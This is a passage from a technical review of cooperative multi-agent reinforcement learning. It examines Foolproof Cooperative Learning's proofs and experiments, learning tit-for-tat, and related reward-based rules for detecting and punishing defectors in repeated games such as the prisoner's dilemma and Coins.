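Player 2 defects in rounds 4 and 6, but the first defection has no consequences because round 4 is an exploration round. By round 5, player 1 has seen all four joint actions. Its Qᶜ contains the totals −2 for mutual cooperation, −3 for a single defection and −4 for mutual defection, so it cooperates in that round. Its two tables about player 2 both contain player 2's payoffs, because the stage has no later steps that could make the tables differ. From these tables, player 1 finds that player 2 can get 0 by defecting against a cooperator, and that player 1 can hold player 2 to −2 by defecting.

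When player 2 defects in round 6, player 1 sets the counter to 2 and defects for the next two rounds. Player 2 gets a total of −4 from rounds 6 to 8, compared with −3 under steady cooperation. Player 1 gets −7 in the same three rounds.

In this run, player 2's defections in rounds 7 and 8 don't extend the punishment. The formula for K relies on this, because it allows the punished player to make its best reply without further punishment. But the preprint's listing keeps checking for defections during punishment. If player 1 followed it literally, the counter would rise to 3 after round 7 and 4 after round 8. Player 2 would then have to cooperate four times in a row, earning −3 each time, before player 1 cooperated again.

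With a punishment length of 1, the literal rule is tit-for-tat, since each defection adds one round of punishment and each act of cooperation ends it. With a length of 2, the remaining rounds of punishment accumulate while a player keeps defecting, which makes it harder for a selfish learner to discover that cooperating gives a higher payoff.

### What FCL assumes

Jacq and colleagues' proof and experiments, which the next section examines, rest on the following assumptions:

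- **A small, repeated game.** The numbers of states and actions are finite, rewards are bounded and don't vary by chance, and every stage ends. The players repeat the game forever and receive a signal whenever it restarts. The tables also have to fit in memory. With five moves each, two players have 25 joint actions per state, and three players have 125.
- **Symmetry and perfect monitoring.** Besides everyone's actions and rewards, the players also see the state.
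- **Communication.** FCL players share the exploration schedule. With three or more players, they may also need to coordinate their random choices during punishment.
- **Shared conventions.** They use the same cycle of roles, the same rule for breaking ties and tables that agree on the best joint action.
- **Endless but increasingly rare exploration.** The players need it to learn the correct values without disrupting cooperation or punishment in the long run.
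- **A single deviator.** Everyone else uses FCL, and no group of players defects together.

Players don't need to know the rewards or transition probabilities in advance. They also don't need a model of how a deviator learns, because the punishment depends only on the deviator's actions and payoffs.

### Earlier combinations of cooperation and defence

In *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, Littman (2001) had already proposed Q-learning with values for joint actions and two ways of treating other players. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes one version for games with friends and another for games with foes. The friend version assumes that the other players will help the learner reach its highest payoff, while the foe version assumes that they will try to minimise its payoff, as in minimax-Q.

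Neither version cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma. A friend learner defects because it plays for its own best outcome, in which it defects and the other player cooperates. A foe learner defects because that guarantees −2 instead of −3. The friend version is useful when the players agree on which outcome is best, and *Pareto Actor-Critic* considers it for such games. Shoham and colleagues report that Friend-or-Foe Q-learning converges to a Nash equilibrium only in a class of games slightly larger than the zero-sum and common-payoff ones.

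FCL's Qᶜ resembles the friend version with everyone's rewards added together, and its punishment tables resemble the foe version from the opponent's point of view. The main difference is that FCL keeps its cooperative and punishment values separate. Jacq and colleagues point out that Friend-or-Foe Q-learning cannot learn tit-for-tat because it uses a single table and is either always cooperative or always defensive. If a selfish opponent starts cooperating, FCL can return to cooperation at once because it still has its cooperative values.

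In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) also kept cooperation and punishment separate, but trained a policy for each before the agent met its partner. They trained neural networks in self-play, rewarding each player for its own score to produce a defecting policy and for the sum of both scores to produce a cooperative one. Their agent, called approximate Markov tit-for-tat, starts with the cooperative policy and switches to the defecting one when its partner has gained too much by departing from cooperation.

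To measure that gain, the agent simulates the rest of the game many times from the current state. Half of the simulations start with the partner's actual move and half with the move that the cooperative policy would have made. The difference in the partner's average reward is its gain, which the agent adds to a running total. When the total passes a threshold, the agent defects for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, and then cooperates again. The agent does all this within one long play of the game, whereas FCL carries punishment over from one stage to the next.

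Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the agent in Coins, a game on a five-by-five board. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. They compared the agent with fixed strategies, including a version of grim trigger that defects forever once its partner makes a move that the cooperative policy would not have made.

| Strategy | Score against a copy of itself | Loss to a constant defector, compared with defecting too | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
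|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | 58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | 63 | 16 | 33 |

The agent did nearly as well with a copy of itself as two unconditional cooperators did together, and it was the only strategy that made cooperation worthwhile for its partner. When Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a new selfish learner against it, the learner learned to cooperate. Learners trained against unconditional cooperators or defectors learned to take every coin.

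This method needs access to the game before the real encounter, and a simulator or accurate value estimates during the encounter. FCL needs neither because it learns as it plays. But FCL judges a partner by its actions, as the grim-trigger strategy in Coins did. Two copies of that strategy scored only 2 because they treated any unexpected move as defection, even when it did no harm. FCL players with identical tables and the same tie-breaking rule avoid this problem with each other, though they could still punish a cooperative stranger for taking a different, equally good route to the goal.

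## Checking Foolproof Cooperative Learning by proof and experiment

Jacq and colleagues' main theorem is that FCL is a learning equilibrium for repeated symmetric games. They first argue that FCL players learn to cooperate with each other. They then consider a single deviator in two cases, one who keeps trying everything and one who leaves part of the game untried. Most of the argument holds or needs only small repairs. But some deviators fit neither case, and if the punishment tables start at the wrong values, such a deviator can defect forever without punishment.

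### Convergence in self-play

When all players use FCL and start with the same tables, nobody defects. They act at random on a shared schedule and otherwise all expect the same joint action, so no punishment ever starts. Exploration never ends, and every action has a positive probability in every exploration step, so Jacq and colleagues conclude that the tables converge to their true values, as in ordinary Q-learning. From then on, the players follow the plan with the highest total, rotate their roles, and know how to punish.

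The outline is sound, but players who explore forever may still stop visiting some states. Suppose they can reach one part of a grid only by taking two random steps in the same stage. If they explore at time t with probability 1/t, the probability of taking both steps falls roughly as 1/t². These probabilities have a finite sum, so the players visit that part of the grid only finitely often and may never discover a better plan that leads through it. They could avoid this by setting aside whole stages for random play, because every such stage has the same chance of reaching a given state.

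The learning rate causes a similar problem. Q-learning converges only if the learning rates for each table entry sum to infinity. In their experiments, Jacq and colleagues set the learning rate to 1 divided by the number of earlier visits to the state, whatever joint action the players had chosen. In a matrix game, which has one state, this is about 1/t in round t. If the players also explore with probability 1/t, exploration leads them to try each of four joint actions with probability 1/(4t). The learning rates for those trials then have an expected sum of only about 0.41, so part of the initial error can remain forever. Counting visits separately for each joint action solves this.

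Exploration doesn't continue indefinitely in the experiments either. On the grids, even with the printed inequality corrected, the expected number of exploratory steps over all time is about 200. A nine-cell grid has 72 arrangements of two players and 25 joint actions in each, so each table has 1,800 entries. The players also learn from ordinary play, but they can't rely on exploration to fill in the entries that ordinary play misses.

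The proof also relies on the value of the best joint action in the cooperation table eventually exceeding that of the second best by more than twice the size of an update. This never happens in Chicken or the altered dilemma, because several joint actions tie for the highest total. These ties cause no problems as long as the players always break them in the same way.

### Deterring a deviator who tries everything

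In the proof's first case, every combination of actions in every state always has a positive probability of occurring later. Jacq and colleagues conclude that the FCL players' tables still converge, but a positive probability isn't enough to ensure this. A deviator who defects with probability 1/t² in round t could defect in any round, but defects fewer than two times on average over the whole repeated game. The first case should therefore include only deviators who let every combination occur infinitely often.

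Once the tables are correct, the formula for the punishment length makes defection unprofitable, provided that cooperation gives each player at least its minimax payoff. Jacq and colleagues try to prove this condition by contradiction in their 2019 preprint, but their argument fails because it would also show, falsely, that nobody can gain by defecting against a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma. The condition is still true, because an equal share of the highest total is never below the minimax payoff in a symmetric game (see the section on choosing a cooperative outcome).

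FCL players don't punish anyone for what happens in exploration steps, so these steps have to be rare enough for the threat of punishment to outweigh what a deviator gains in them. Let L be the deviator's average loss per stage when the others aren't exploring, and G its average gain when they are. Deviating doesn't pay if the share of exploration is at most

L / (L + G).

A player that always defects in the dilemma and is punished for two stages each time averages −4/3 instead of −1, a loss of 1/3. It gains 1/2 in exploration rounds, so the threshold is 40%, and the schedule for matrix games falls below that in the third round. With one stage of punishment, the minimum from the formula, the loss and the threshold are both 0.

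A deviator who defects only in exploration rounds loses nothing in the other rounds, so its threshold is 0 no matter how long the punishment lasts. The proof's method of waiting until exploration falls below the threshold therefore doesn't work against it. But if the players explore with probability 1/t, the deviator's expected total gain over the first million rounds is only about 7 points, and its average gain per round approaches 0. The theorem still holds because it concerns only the long-run average.

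The stage T_g in the definition can't depend on the deviator, but the waiting time in the proof does, because a deviator could avoid an action for a million stages before letting the others see its effects. This mismatch doesn't affect the theorem, because a finite delay doesn't change the long-run average.

The delay matters to a designer who needs results in reasonable time. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved a time limit for matrix games that holds against every deviator, but FCL has no such limit.

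### A deviator who hides part of the game

In the second case, the deviator eventually stops using some action in some state. A player who always defects, for example, never shows the others what it would get by cooperating. Jacq and colleagues consider the smaller game made up only of the states and actions the deviator keeps using. If the other players limit themselves to these too, the smaller game is also symmetric, so they can learn to cooperate and punish within it. Cooperation in the smaller game can't be worth more than in the full one, so the deviator gains nothing.

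For two-player matrix games, this argument shows that an adequate punishment exists. But FCL never limits the players to the smaller game. It calculates punishments from the whole table, including entries that still have their starting values.

Neither case covers a deviator that keeps using all its actions but avoids one combination of them. Suppose that player 1 uses FCL in the prisoner's dilemma with prison sentences, and that every entry starts at −10 in its cooperation table and at 5 in its punishment table. The preprint allows arbitrary starting values. Player 2 defects whenever it is certain that player 1 will cooperate, and cooperates in all other rounds, including every exploration round. It can predict player 1's moves because, apart from exploration, they follow from the algorithm and the history both players have seen.

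Mutual defection never occurs. Player 1 sees the other three joint actions, finds that mutual cooperation has the highest total, and cooperates. When player 2 defects, player 1 consults what it has learned about player 2's payoffs:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | −1 | 0 |
| Player 1 defects | −3 | 5 (starting value) |

According to this table, player 2 could get 5 if player 1 defected, but at most 0 if player 1 cooperated. Cooperating therefore looks like the harshest punishment, and the minimax payoff appears to be 0. Because this is more than the cooperative payoff of −1, the formula for the punishment length gives −1. Player 1 goes on cooperating, so player 2 averages 0 in the long run instead of −1. With these starting values, FCL is not a learning equilibrium.

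The obvious repair is to adopt Brafman and Tennenholtz's assumption that an untried joint action gives the deviator the lowest possible payoff. If the last entry started at −3, player 1 would punish by defecting. Player 2 could then keep mutual defection hidden only by cooperating and accepting −3. The repair requires a known lower bound on the payoffs. FCL would also need a rule for incomplete tables that make the formula negative, such as continuing to punish until the tables improve. In games with many states, chance events can push an estimate above its true value even if it starts low, so a proof would have to show that a deviator can't profit from such errors. Without such a proof, the theorem is well supported for deviators who let the others learn the tables, but not for all deviators.

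*Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, a June 2020 draft by Clifton and Riché, contains a theorem that states the missing condition explicitly. Their agents divide time into blocks. They learn a cooperative or a punishing strategy in the first part of each block and use it in the second. They punish for one block if the other player defected in the previous one. The theorem assumes that the punishment approaches its full strength at a known rate against every possible opponent, which rules out the kind of hiding described above. It also assumes that average rewards settle regardless of the starting state, and that the share of time spent learning approaches zero. Clifton and Riché leave open when these assumptions hold, but suggest that existing convergence results for deep Q-networks, which replace the table of values with a neural network, could supply the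 learning rates.

### Two-player experiments

Jacq and colleagues tested FCL by playing it against two selfish learners, ordinary Q-learning and policy gradient, and against itself. If FCL forms a learning equilibrium, neither selfish learner should score higher against it than FCL does. They averaged the scores over 20 runs for each pairing and compared them with the score two selfish learners reach against each other.

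The selfish Q-learner used learning rates and an exploration process similar to FCL's, but had its own random seed. The policy-gradient learner stored its strategy in a table and adjusted it with Adam, a standard optimisation method, at a learning rate of 0.1. The preprint's plots cover 100 rounds for the matrix games and 6,000 iterations for the grid games, where a stage ended after 30 steps if no player had reached a goal.

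The table shows the theory's predictions for the four matrix games. The predictions for the first three assume two stages of punishment, as in the experiments. The persistent defector defects whenever the others aren't punishing it, and plays its best reply when they are.

| | Each player's average under cooperation | Persistent defector's average | Selfish learners' score in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
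| Prisoner's dilemma | −1 | −1.33 | Below FCL's |
| Altered dilemma | 3.5 | 1 | Below FCL's |
| Chicken | 2 | 1.67 | Below FCL's |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0 | 0 | Equal to FCL's |

In the first three games, the selfish learners fell behind after the initial rounds, once punishment outweighed their gains. In rock-paper-scissors, FCL learned to punish by playing at random forever, and every algorithm averaged 0 against it.

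The four grid games use the same moves and coin-flip rule as the grid dilemma in the first section, and players can't swap cells.

- **Grid prisoner's dilemma.** This is a version of that earlier game, with private goals and a shared one.
- **Compromise and Coordination.** Each player has its own goal worth 100, and the players can get in each other's way.
- **Temptation.** Jacq and colleagues designed this game to represent a limited resource. A player who reaches a cell at the side gets 20 and costs the other player 10. A player who reaches a cell at the bottom gets 40 and costs the other 20. They compare going to the side with taking the resource immediately, and going to the bottom with waiting for winter.

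In all four games, selfish learners ended up with lower scores than FCL when playing against FCL.

Temptation is a weaker test of deterrence than its name suggests. If both players reach the bottom together, each gets 40 − 20 = 20. If one goes to the side first, it also gets 20, while the other loses 10. These experiments don't discount future rewards, so a player gains nothing by grabbing the resource from a partner who is waiting. Two selfish players may still both go to the side, where they get 10 each, because a player who waits alone risks losing 10.

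Jacq and colleagues report these results as learning curves, without a table of final scores. The curves show what each algorithm earned against FCL but not what its FCL opponent earned, so they don't show how much reward FCL loses by punishing.

### Three players and a cake

To test FCL with more than two players, Jacq and colleagues invented a game in which N players each choose to share a cake, rob it or poison it. If everyone shares, they divide the cake's value of 1 equally. If anyone robs, one robber chosen at random gets 0.5 and everyone else gets nothing. Each poisoner lowers the value of the cake by 1/(N − 1) and receives nothing. With three players, each gets 1/3 if all share, while a single robber gets 0.5.

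Two FCL players can punish the third by both poisoning the cake. The cost is then 1, so the third player gets −0.5 by robbing and 0 by sharing. Its minimax payoff is 0, and the formula gives

K = ⌈(1/2 − 1/3) / (1/3 − 0)⌉ = 1.

A player who robs, accepts 0 during one stage of punishment and then robs again averages 0.25. With the extra stage of punishment, its average falls to about 0.17. Both averages are below 1/3.

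In the experiment, a Q-learner that played with two FCL players learned to share, and its score reached that of a third FCL player. Jacq and colleagues do not report the same result for policy gradient.

This lesson is easier to learn in the cake game than in the prisoner's dilemma. A Q-learner in a matrix game with a single state keeps one value for each action and can't tell whether the others are punishing it. In the dilemma, it gets −2 for defecting during punishment and −3 for cooperating, so cooperating then makes cooperation look even worse. In the cake game, robbing is the worst action during punishment, so a learner that tries sharing immediately does better. Jacq and colleagues suggest future work on making the cooperative response easier to learn.

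The Q-learner explored less over time, which may also have helped. Meylahn and Schäfer cite Abada and Lambin, who identified this kind of decline as a major cause of cooperative behaviour in pricing algorithms. Apparent schemes of reward and punishment may be by-products of how the algorithms learn. A Q-learner that stops exploring while it happens to be sharing will keep sharing, even if the threat of punishment would not deter a learner that kept exploring. Running the same game with constant exploration would help separate the effect of punishment from that of declining exploration.

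This game can't show how FCL handles coalitions. Two players who rob together get a total of 0.5, while sharing would give them 2/3, so they have nothing to gain from robbing even if nobody punishes them. The theorem doesn't cover coalitions either.

### How much the experiments show

The experiments support only the claim that two simple selfish learners don't profit from playing against FCL in small games. The preprint concluded that "no algorithm performs better than FCL against FCL", but the published version narrowed this to the algorithms tested.

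Jacq and colleagues explain that they left out more intelligent opponents because those are easier to cooperate with, and they wanted to show that FCL withstands defectors. But an intelligent opponent can also be better at finding weaknesses. Brafman and Tennenholtz suggested a more demanding test in 2004, which checks whether a learner that knows its opponent's algorithm can use that knowledge to raise its average payoff. The deviator who hides mutual defection raises its payoff in this way. A simpler version of the test would give a Q-learner access to FCL's punishment counter and exploration schedule and train it for as long as necessary. If even that learner came to cooperate, it would be much stronger evidence that FCL withstands selfish learners than the failures of a learner that can't tell when it is being punished.

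### Neural networks and partial observation

FCL appears to have no direct extension to neural networks or to games in which players see only part of the state. The closest neural counterpart is learning tit-for-tat (L-TFT), which Clifton and Riché presented in October 2020. An L-TFT agent cooperates using a deep Q-network trained on the sum of both players' rewards, and punishes using another trained on the negative of its opponent's reward. It has no shared exploration schedule and must judge from its opponent's actions whether the opponent is learning to cooperate.

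Clifton and Riché tested L-TFT in a prisoner's dilemma with noisy payoffs and in Coins, the board game that Lerer and Peysakhovich had used. Two L-TFT agents learned to cooperate fully in both. L-TFT trains its punishing network with ordinary Q-learning, so it doesn't have to solve a linear program at every update, as FCL does. But the network learns to hurt the opponent given how the opponent currently behaves, so the punishment isn't guaranteed to work if the opponent adapts. L-TFT also punishes for one episode after each detected defection, instead of calculating how long to punish. In the prisoner's dilemma, this only cancels the gain from one episode of defecting.

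In *Tackling Asymmetric and Circular Sequential Social Dilemmas with Reinforcement Learning*, Le Gléau, Lemlouma and colleagues (2022) studied groups in which players can't repay each other directly. For example, A may be able to help only B, B only C, and C only A. Ordinary tit-for-tat fails here because B can't return A's favour. Their agents keep a graph of who could help whom and who actually does, and use it to decide whom to help. The researchers tested the agents in a grid game where four players collect coins. A player gets 2 whenever anyone collects a coin of its colour, and loses 1 for collecting a coin of another colour. The agents did better than selfish ones, although they had trouble detecting the graph accurately. Unlike FCL players, these agents train their strategies in advance by self-play, and they observe the full state and all actions.

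FCL is harder to use in games with hidden information, because its tables have an entry for every joint action. According to *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (2020), a player who can't see its opponents' actions can't learn how the state changes, even from infinitely many stages. The paper still gives an algorithm for this setting whose total shortfall from the player's own minimax payoff grows only as K^(2/3) after K stages, so the average shortfall approaches 0. A punisher who sees the deviator's rewards but not its actions could in principle run such an algorithm on the negative of those rewards.

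*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (2022) proves that when the state is also hidden, a player who cannot see its opponent's observations or actions may need exponentially long to secure its minimax payoff. This holds even if the opponent uses a fixed strategy that the player knows, so that the player only has to learn how observations relate to states. FCL's punishments rely on the same kind of minimax calculation, applied to the deviator's payoff, so replacing its tables with neural networks would not be enough to make them work in such games.

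More recent work on deep learning in partially observable games aims instead to learn equilibrium play within a game. *DNQ* (2026) trains networks for games with many players by computing an equilibrium at each visited state and using it as the training target. To reduce the computation needed to solve so many games, it estimates values for pairs of players instead of for the whole group at once. It does not establish whether a player would gain by choosing a different learning algorithm.

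## Telling defection from exploration

Players who use Foolproof Cooperative Learning know when their partners are exploring, because a shared seed sets the schedule. Algorithms from different designers may not share a seed. Without one, a player has to infer whether a partner's unexpected move was exploration or selfish defection.

### False alarms and missed defections

A player can err by punishing a cooperator or by sparing a defector, and either mistake can break an equilibrium. Suppose two tit-for-tat players in the prisoner's dilemma occasionally explore by doing the opposite of what tit-for-tat prescribes. One of these moves makes them take turns defecting, and another can restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection. However rare these moves are, the players eventually spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes, so their average payoff is −1.5 instead of the −1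 from mutual cooperation. If one of them switched to unconditional cooperation, it would average nearly −1, so tit-for-tat is no longer a best reply to itself.

Suppose a player avoids such feuds by ignoring defections as long as they make up at most 10% of its partner's moves. A selfish partner can then deliberately defect in 10% of rounds and average −0.9, more than it would get by cooperating.

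*Test-then-Punish* uses a statistical test instead of a fixed allowance. Suppose the players agree that each will defect at random in 10% of rounds. Each player keeps a score for its partner, starting at 1. After every round, the player multiplies this score by the observed frequency of the partner's latest move, divided by the agreed probability of that move. An honest partner's score rarely grows large, while a deviator's score eventually grows exponentially. If both players punish forever once a score reaches 40, the chance that they punish an honest partner is at most 5%, however long they play.

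A partner that defects in 20% of rounds reaches a score of 40 after roughly 130 rounds and has gained about 13 points by then. One that defects in 11% of rounds takes about 15,000 rounds and gains about 150 points, so the subtler deviator gains more before punishment starts. These gains don't affect a long-run average, but they matter to a player who discounts the future. With the dilemma's payoffs, grim trigger deters a player whose discount factor is at least 0.5 if detection is immediate. If detection can take 100 rounds, the discount factor raised to the power of 100 must be at least about 0.5, so the discount factor itself must be at least about 0.993.

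This test assumes that a deviator chooses its moves with fixed probabilities. But a learner, even an honest one, changes its plan and its rate of exploration over time, so there are no agreed probabilities to compare its moves with.

### How learning tit-for-tat tests its partner

Clifton and Riché designed learning tit-for-tat (L-TFT) for partners of this kind. An L-TFT player sees the state and everyone's actions and rewards, but not the probabilities with which its partner chooses actions. Besides its cooperative policy, trained on the summed rewards, and its punishing policy, trained on the negative of its partner's reward, it maintains two models of its partner:

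- **A cooperative model of the partner.** This model assumes that the partner also learns from the summed rewards and explores by choosing each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's estimated value. The temperature τ sets the amount of randomness and falls over time. The player doesn't know its partner's starting temperature, so it tries several and keeps the one that best fits the partner's past moves.
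- **A flexible model of the partner.** This is a network that learns to predict the partner's moves from the state, without assuming anything about the partner's goals.

If the partner is honest, the cooperative model should predict its moves about as well as the flexible one. L-TFT tests this at the end of every 20-round episode, using the log probability that each model gave to each recent move. To account for chance, it uses the bootstrap, resampling both records many times and comparing the two models' means each time. If the cooperative model's mean is lower in more than a share q of the resamples, L-TFT classifies the partner as defecting. In practice, it averages the test result with those of recent episodes to make it more stable.

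Suppose the partner has defected in 6 of its last 20 moves. The cooperative model gave each defection a probability of 10%, as exploration, while the flexible model has learned to expect defections 30% of the time. The difference is negative in about 74% of resamples, so a player with q = 0.55 would punish but one with q = 0.95 would not, since a higher q makes a player more lenient.

After detecting a defection, L-TFT uses its punishing policy for one episode and announces this. A partner that also uses L-TFT doesn't retaliate or update its models while the announcement lasts. Without the announcement, the partner would mistake the punishment for a defection and punish it in turn. But the rule doesn't check whether an announcement is justified, so taken literally, it would let a deviator defect safely by claiming in every episode to be punishing.

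The test can also mistake harmless differences for defection. In Coins, a player can often reach a coin by several equally short routes. The estimated values of these routes differ slightly, and at a low temperature even a slight difference makes the cooperative model predict one route with near certainty. Clifton and Riché therefore treated actions with nearly equal values as equally good when calculating the action probabilities.

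### An exploiter that simulates the test

To challenge L-TFT, Clifton and Riché built an exploiter that runs a copy of the test on its own behaviour. It follows the cooperative policy when it predicts that L-TFT would detect a defection, and otherwise acts as a selfish learner would. In the main experiments, they gave it the value of q, 0.95.

In both the prisoner's dilemma and Coins, L-TFT ended up cooperating fully with this exploiter, as it did with a copy of itself. The exploiter apparently came to expect that L-TFT would detect any defection. The naive selfish learner kept provoking punishment. In the dilemma, its network receives only the previous round's actions, so the learner can't tell whether it is being punished or connect the punishment with a defection in an earlier episode.

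A designer wouldn't normally know another designer's value of q, so Clifton and Riché set up a learning game between two principals, the agents' owners. Principal 1 chooses q for an L-TFT agent, and principal 2 chooses either L-TFT or an exploiter, along with a value of q. Clifton and Riché averaged payoffs over ten runs, using the first 4,000 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma in each. Principal 1's payoff is listed first in each cell.

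| Principal 2's choice | Principal 1 chooses q = 0.55 | Principal 1 chooses q = 0.75 | Principal 1 chooses q = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-TFT, 0.55 | −1.28, −1.20 | −1.44, −0.97 | −1.21, −1.06 |
| L-TFT, 0.75 | −0.97, −1.48 | −1.13, −1.10 | −1.12, −1.10 |
| L-TFT, 0.95 | −0.98, −1.38 | −1.09, −1.13 | −1.11, −1.11 |
| Exploiter, 0.55 | −1.03, −1.41 | −1.19, −1.11 | −1.20, −1.06 |
| Exploiter, 0.75 | −1.06, −1.43 | −1.25, −1.11 | −1.27, −1.03 |
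| Exploiter, 0.95 | −0.91, −1.81 | −1.21, −1.35 | −1.41, −0.98 |

When both players use the lenient version, with q = 0.95, each gets −1.11. If principal 2 switches to the matching exploiter, it gets −0.98 and its victim gets −1.41, so the exploiter gains 0.13 per round and the victim loses 0.30. A strict test, with q = 0.55, prevents this. An exploiter that expects q = 0.95 then gets only −1.81, because it takes risks that the strict player punishes. But honest players do worse with the strict test. Two L-TFT players with q = 0.55 average about −1.24, compared with −1.11 for two lenient ones.

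So neither principal has a single best choice. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, principal 1 chooses q = 0.95 with probability 0.88 and q = 0.55 with probability 0.12. Principal 2 chooses L-TFT with q = 0.55 with probability 0.88 and the exploiter with q = 0.95 with probability 0.12. The expected payoffs are −1.23 and −1.08, both well above the −2 of mutual defection.

These probabilities are rough, because the payoffs have standard errors of up to 0.1. Two cells describe the same match between L-TFT players with q = 0.55 and q = 0.95, with the roles reversed. The lenient player gets −1.38 in one and −1.21 in the other, a difference of 0.17, which is larger than the exploiter's gain of 0.13.

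Over longer horizons, L-TFT converged to mutual cooperation against every opponent in the table, with payoffs within 0.03 of −1. Early in a game, a defection doesn't stand out because an honest learner makes many exploratory moves and the models are still inaccurate. If the cooperative model gives a defection a probability of 30%, three defections in a row have a probability of 2.7%. Once exploration has fallen enough to make the probability of a defection 1%, three in a row have a probability of one in a million. In Clifton and Riché's main runs of the dilemma, the temperature kept falling until episode 3,000, while 4,000 rounds make up only 200 episodes.

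The early losses also become less important with time. At −1.41 per round, the lenient player loses 1,640 points over 4,000 rounds compared with full cooperation. If both players cooperate from then on, the average loss falls below 0.002 per round after a million rounds. The loss doesn't affect the long-run condition for a learning equilibrium, but it still matters to a principal that deploys its agent for only a few thousand rounds.

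### Judging by one's own rewards

L-TFT needs to see its partner's actions and rewards. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, proposed a rule that uses neither. The agent cooperates while its own average reward is above a threshold and defects while it is below. The threshold is

T = (1 − α)·ρ_CC + α·ρ_CD,

where ρ_CC is the agent's average reward when both players cooperate, ρ_CD is its average when it cooperates and its partner defects, and α sets how lenient it is. In the prisoner's dilemma with α = 0.1, the threshold is −1.2. A constant defector quickly pushes the agent's average below this, and from then on both get −2.

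Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that, in the long run, the agent cooperates fully with a cooperator, and that a partner who leaves the agent's average below T gets no more than it would from mutual defection. The proof requires long-run average rewards to be independent of the starting state. A partner can still gain by defecting while staying just within the threshold. For example, a partner who defects in 5% of rounds gets −0.95 and is never punished, because the agent's average of −1.1 is above the threshold of −1.2. A smaller α reduces this gain but makes false alarms more likely.

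They tested the rule in Fishery, where two players live on opposite sides of a lake and can't see each other. Fish start young on one side and mature as they swim to the other. A young fish is worth 1 and a mature one 3, so cooperation means letting young fish pass. The agents learned a cooperative and a selfish policy in advance, and set the threshold by simulating many games with each kind of partner. The agents cooperated with each other, and defectors couldn't exploit them for long.

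The rule is slow when rewards depend heavily on chance. In a version of the video game Pong, a player who scores gains 1 and the opponent loses 2, so the best joint plan is to hit the ball gently back and forth. In a risky version, the opponent instead loses 20 with a probability of 10%, so the expected loss is the same. Peysakhovich and Lerer compared their rule with approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which estimates the expected effect of each action instead of waiting for the result.

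| | Score against a copy of itself | Loss to a constant defector, compared with defecting too | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own rewards, ordinary Pong | 0 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Expected effects, ordinary Pong | −1.6 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Own rewards, risky Pong | −0.2 | 12.2 | −5.7 |
| Expected effects, risky Pong | −3.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

In ordinary Pong, the simpler rule did slightly better on all three measures. In 1,000-step games of risky Pong, a defector could score many points before an unlucky draw lowered the agent's average, so it gained by defecting.

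*Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) also has each learner monitor its own payoffs. The learner simulates the other players' algorithms to work out what it should be earning. If it earns significantly less, it permanently switches to an algorithm with no swap regret. Switching limits the harm a defector can do to the learner, but the defector may still profit because the new algorithm isn't designed to punish anyone.

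Reciprocal Q-Augmentation, the method that Morri and colleagues tested in their asymmetric dilemma, combines actions with the agent's own rewards. The agent asks how much value it would expect if its partner moved as the agent itself would when cooperating. It subtracts the value that it expects after the partner's actual move, and adds the difference δ to a running total:

G ← max(0, G + δ).

When G passes a threshold, the agent defects for K steps, then resets G to zero and resumes cooperating. Because G can't fall below zero, a partner's past cooperation can't offset its later defections. Under Peysakhovich and Lerer's rule it can, so in the dilemma with a threshold of −1.2, a partner that has cooperated for 1,000 rounds can defect more than 100 times in a row before the agent reacts.

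Morri and colleagues' agent achieved a total payoff of 5.99 out of a possible 6 in the prisoner's dilemma against a partner learning by PPO, while still learning its own policies. Two PPO learners reached only 2. But in a game where players have to share the work of cleaning a river so that apples will grow, an agent that always cooperated reached a total of 18, slightly more than the 16 reached by one that punished. Poor coordination was a bigger problem in that game than selfishness, and punishing it didn't help.

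In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026), the agents learn what counts as defection. Each agent trains a network to predict which of another player's actions would hurt the agent most, and gives up some of its own reward to fine that player in proportion to the harm. In Coins, the group's total reward was 24.6 with this network and 0.01 without it. The agents also punish less often if punishment hasn't reduced defection, so they lose less reward fining a player who won't change. This suits a group in which everyone is learning. But a deviator who keeps defecting long enough can expect the fines to become rare, so the method doesn't give the protection that a learning equilibrium requires.

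### Recovering from mistakes

Since no test is perfect, players need to recover from false alarms. A rule based on the average of all past rewards recovers slowly. If an agent with a threshold of −1.2 has averaged −2 over 100 rounds of mutual defection, its partner must cooperate about 67 times, getting −3 each time while the agent defects, before the agent cooperates again. After 1,000 rounds of mutual defection, the partner would have to do this about 667 times. Peysakhovich and Lerer call this "giving flowers to apologize".

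In *Robust Learning Equilibrium*, Ashlagi and colleagues studied how much of the past an algorithm should remember. Their robust equilibrium survives any finite number of mistaken moves. They extended it to monitoring failures, in which players receive false information for a finite time. They treated each possible pattern of failures as a separate game in the class. The algorithms must be in equilibrium in every game, even though the players don't know which signals were false.

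Their example is a repeated auction in which the highest bidder wins an item and pays its bid. Bidders see only the winning bid and how many of them made it. Each bids one more than the highest competing bid it remembers, up to one less than the item is worth to it. If the item is worth 7 to the first bidder and 5 to the second, both start at 1 and raise their bids until the second stops at 4 and the first wins with 5. The first then earns 2 per round and the second nothing.

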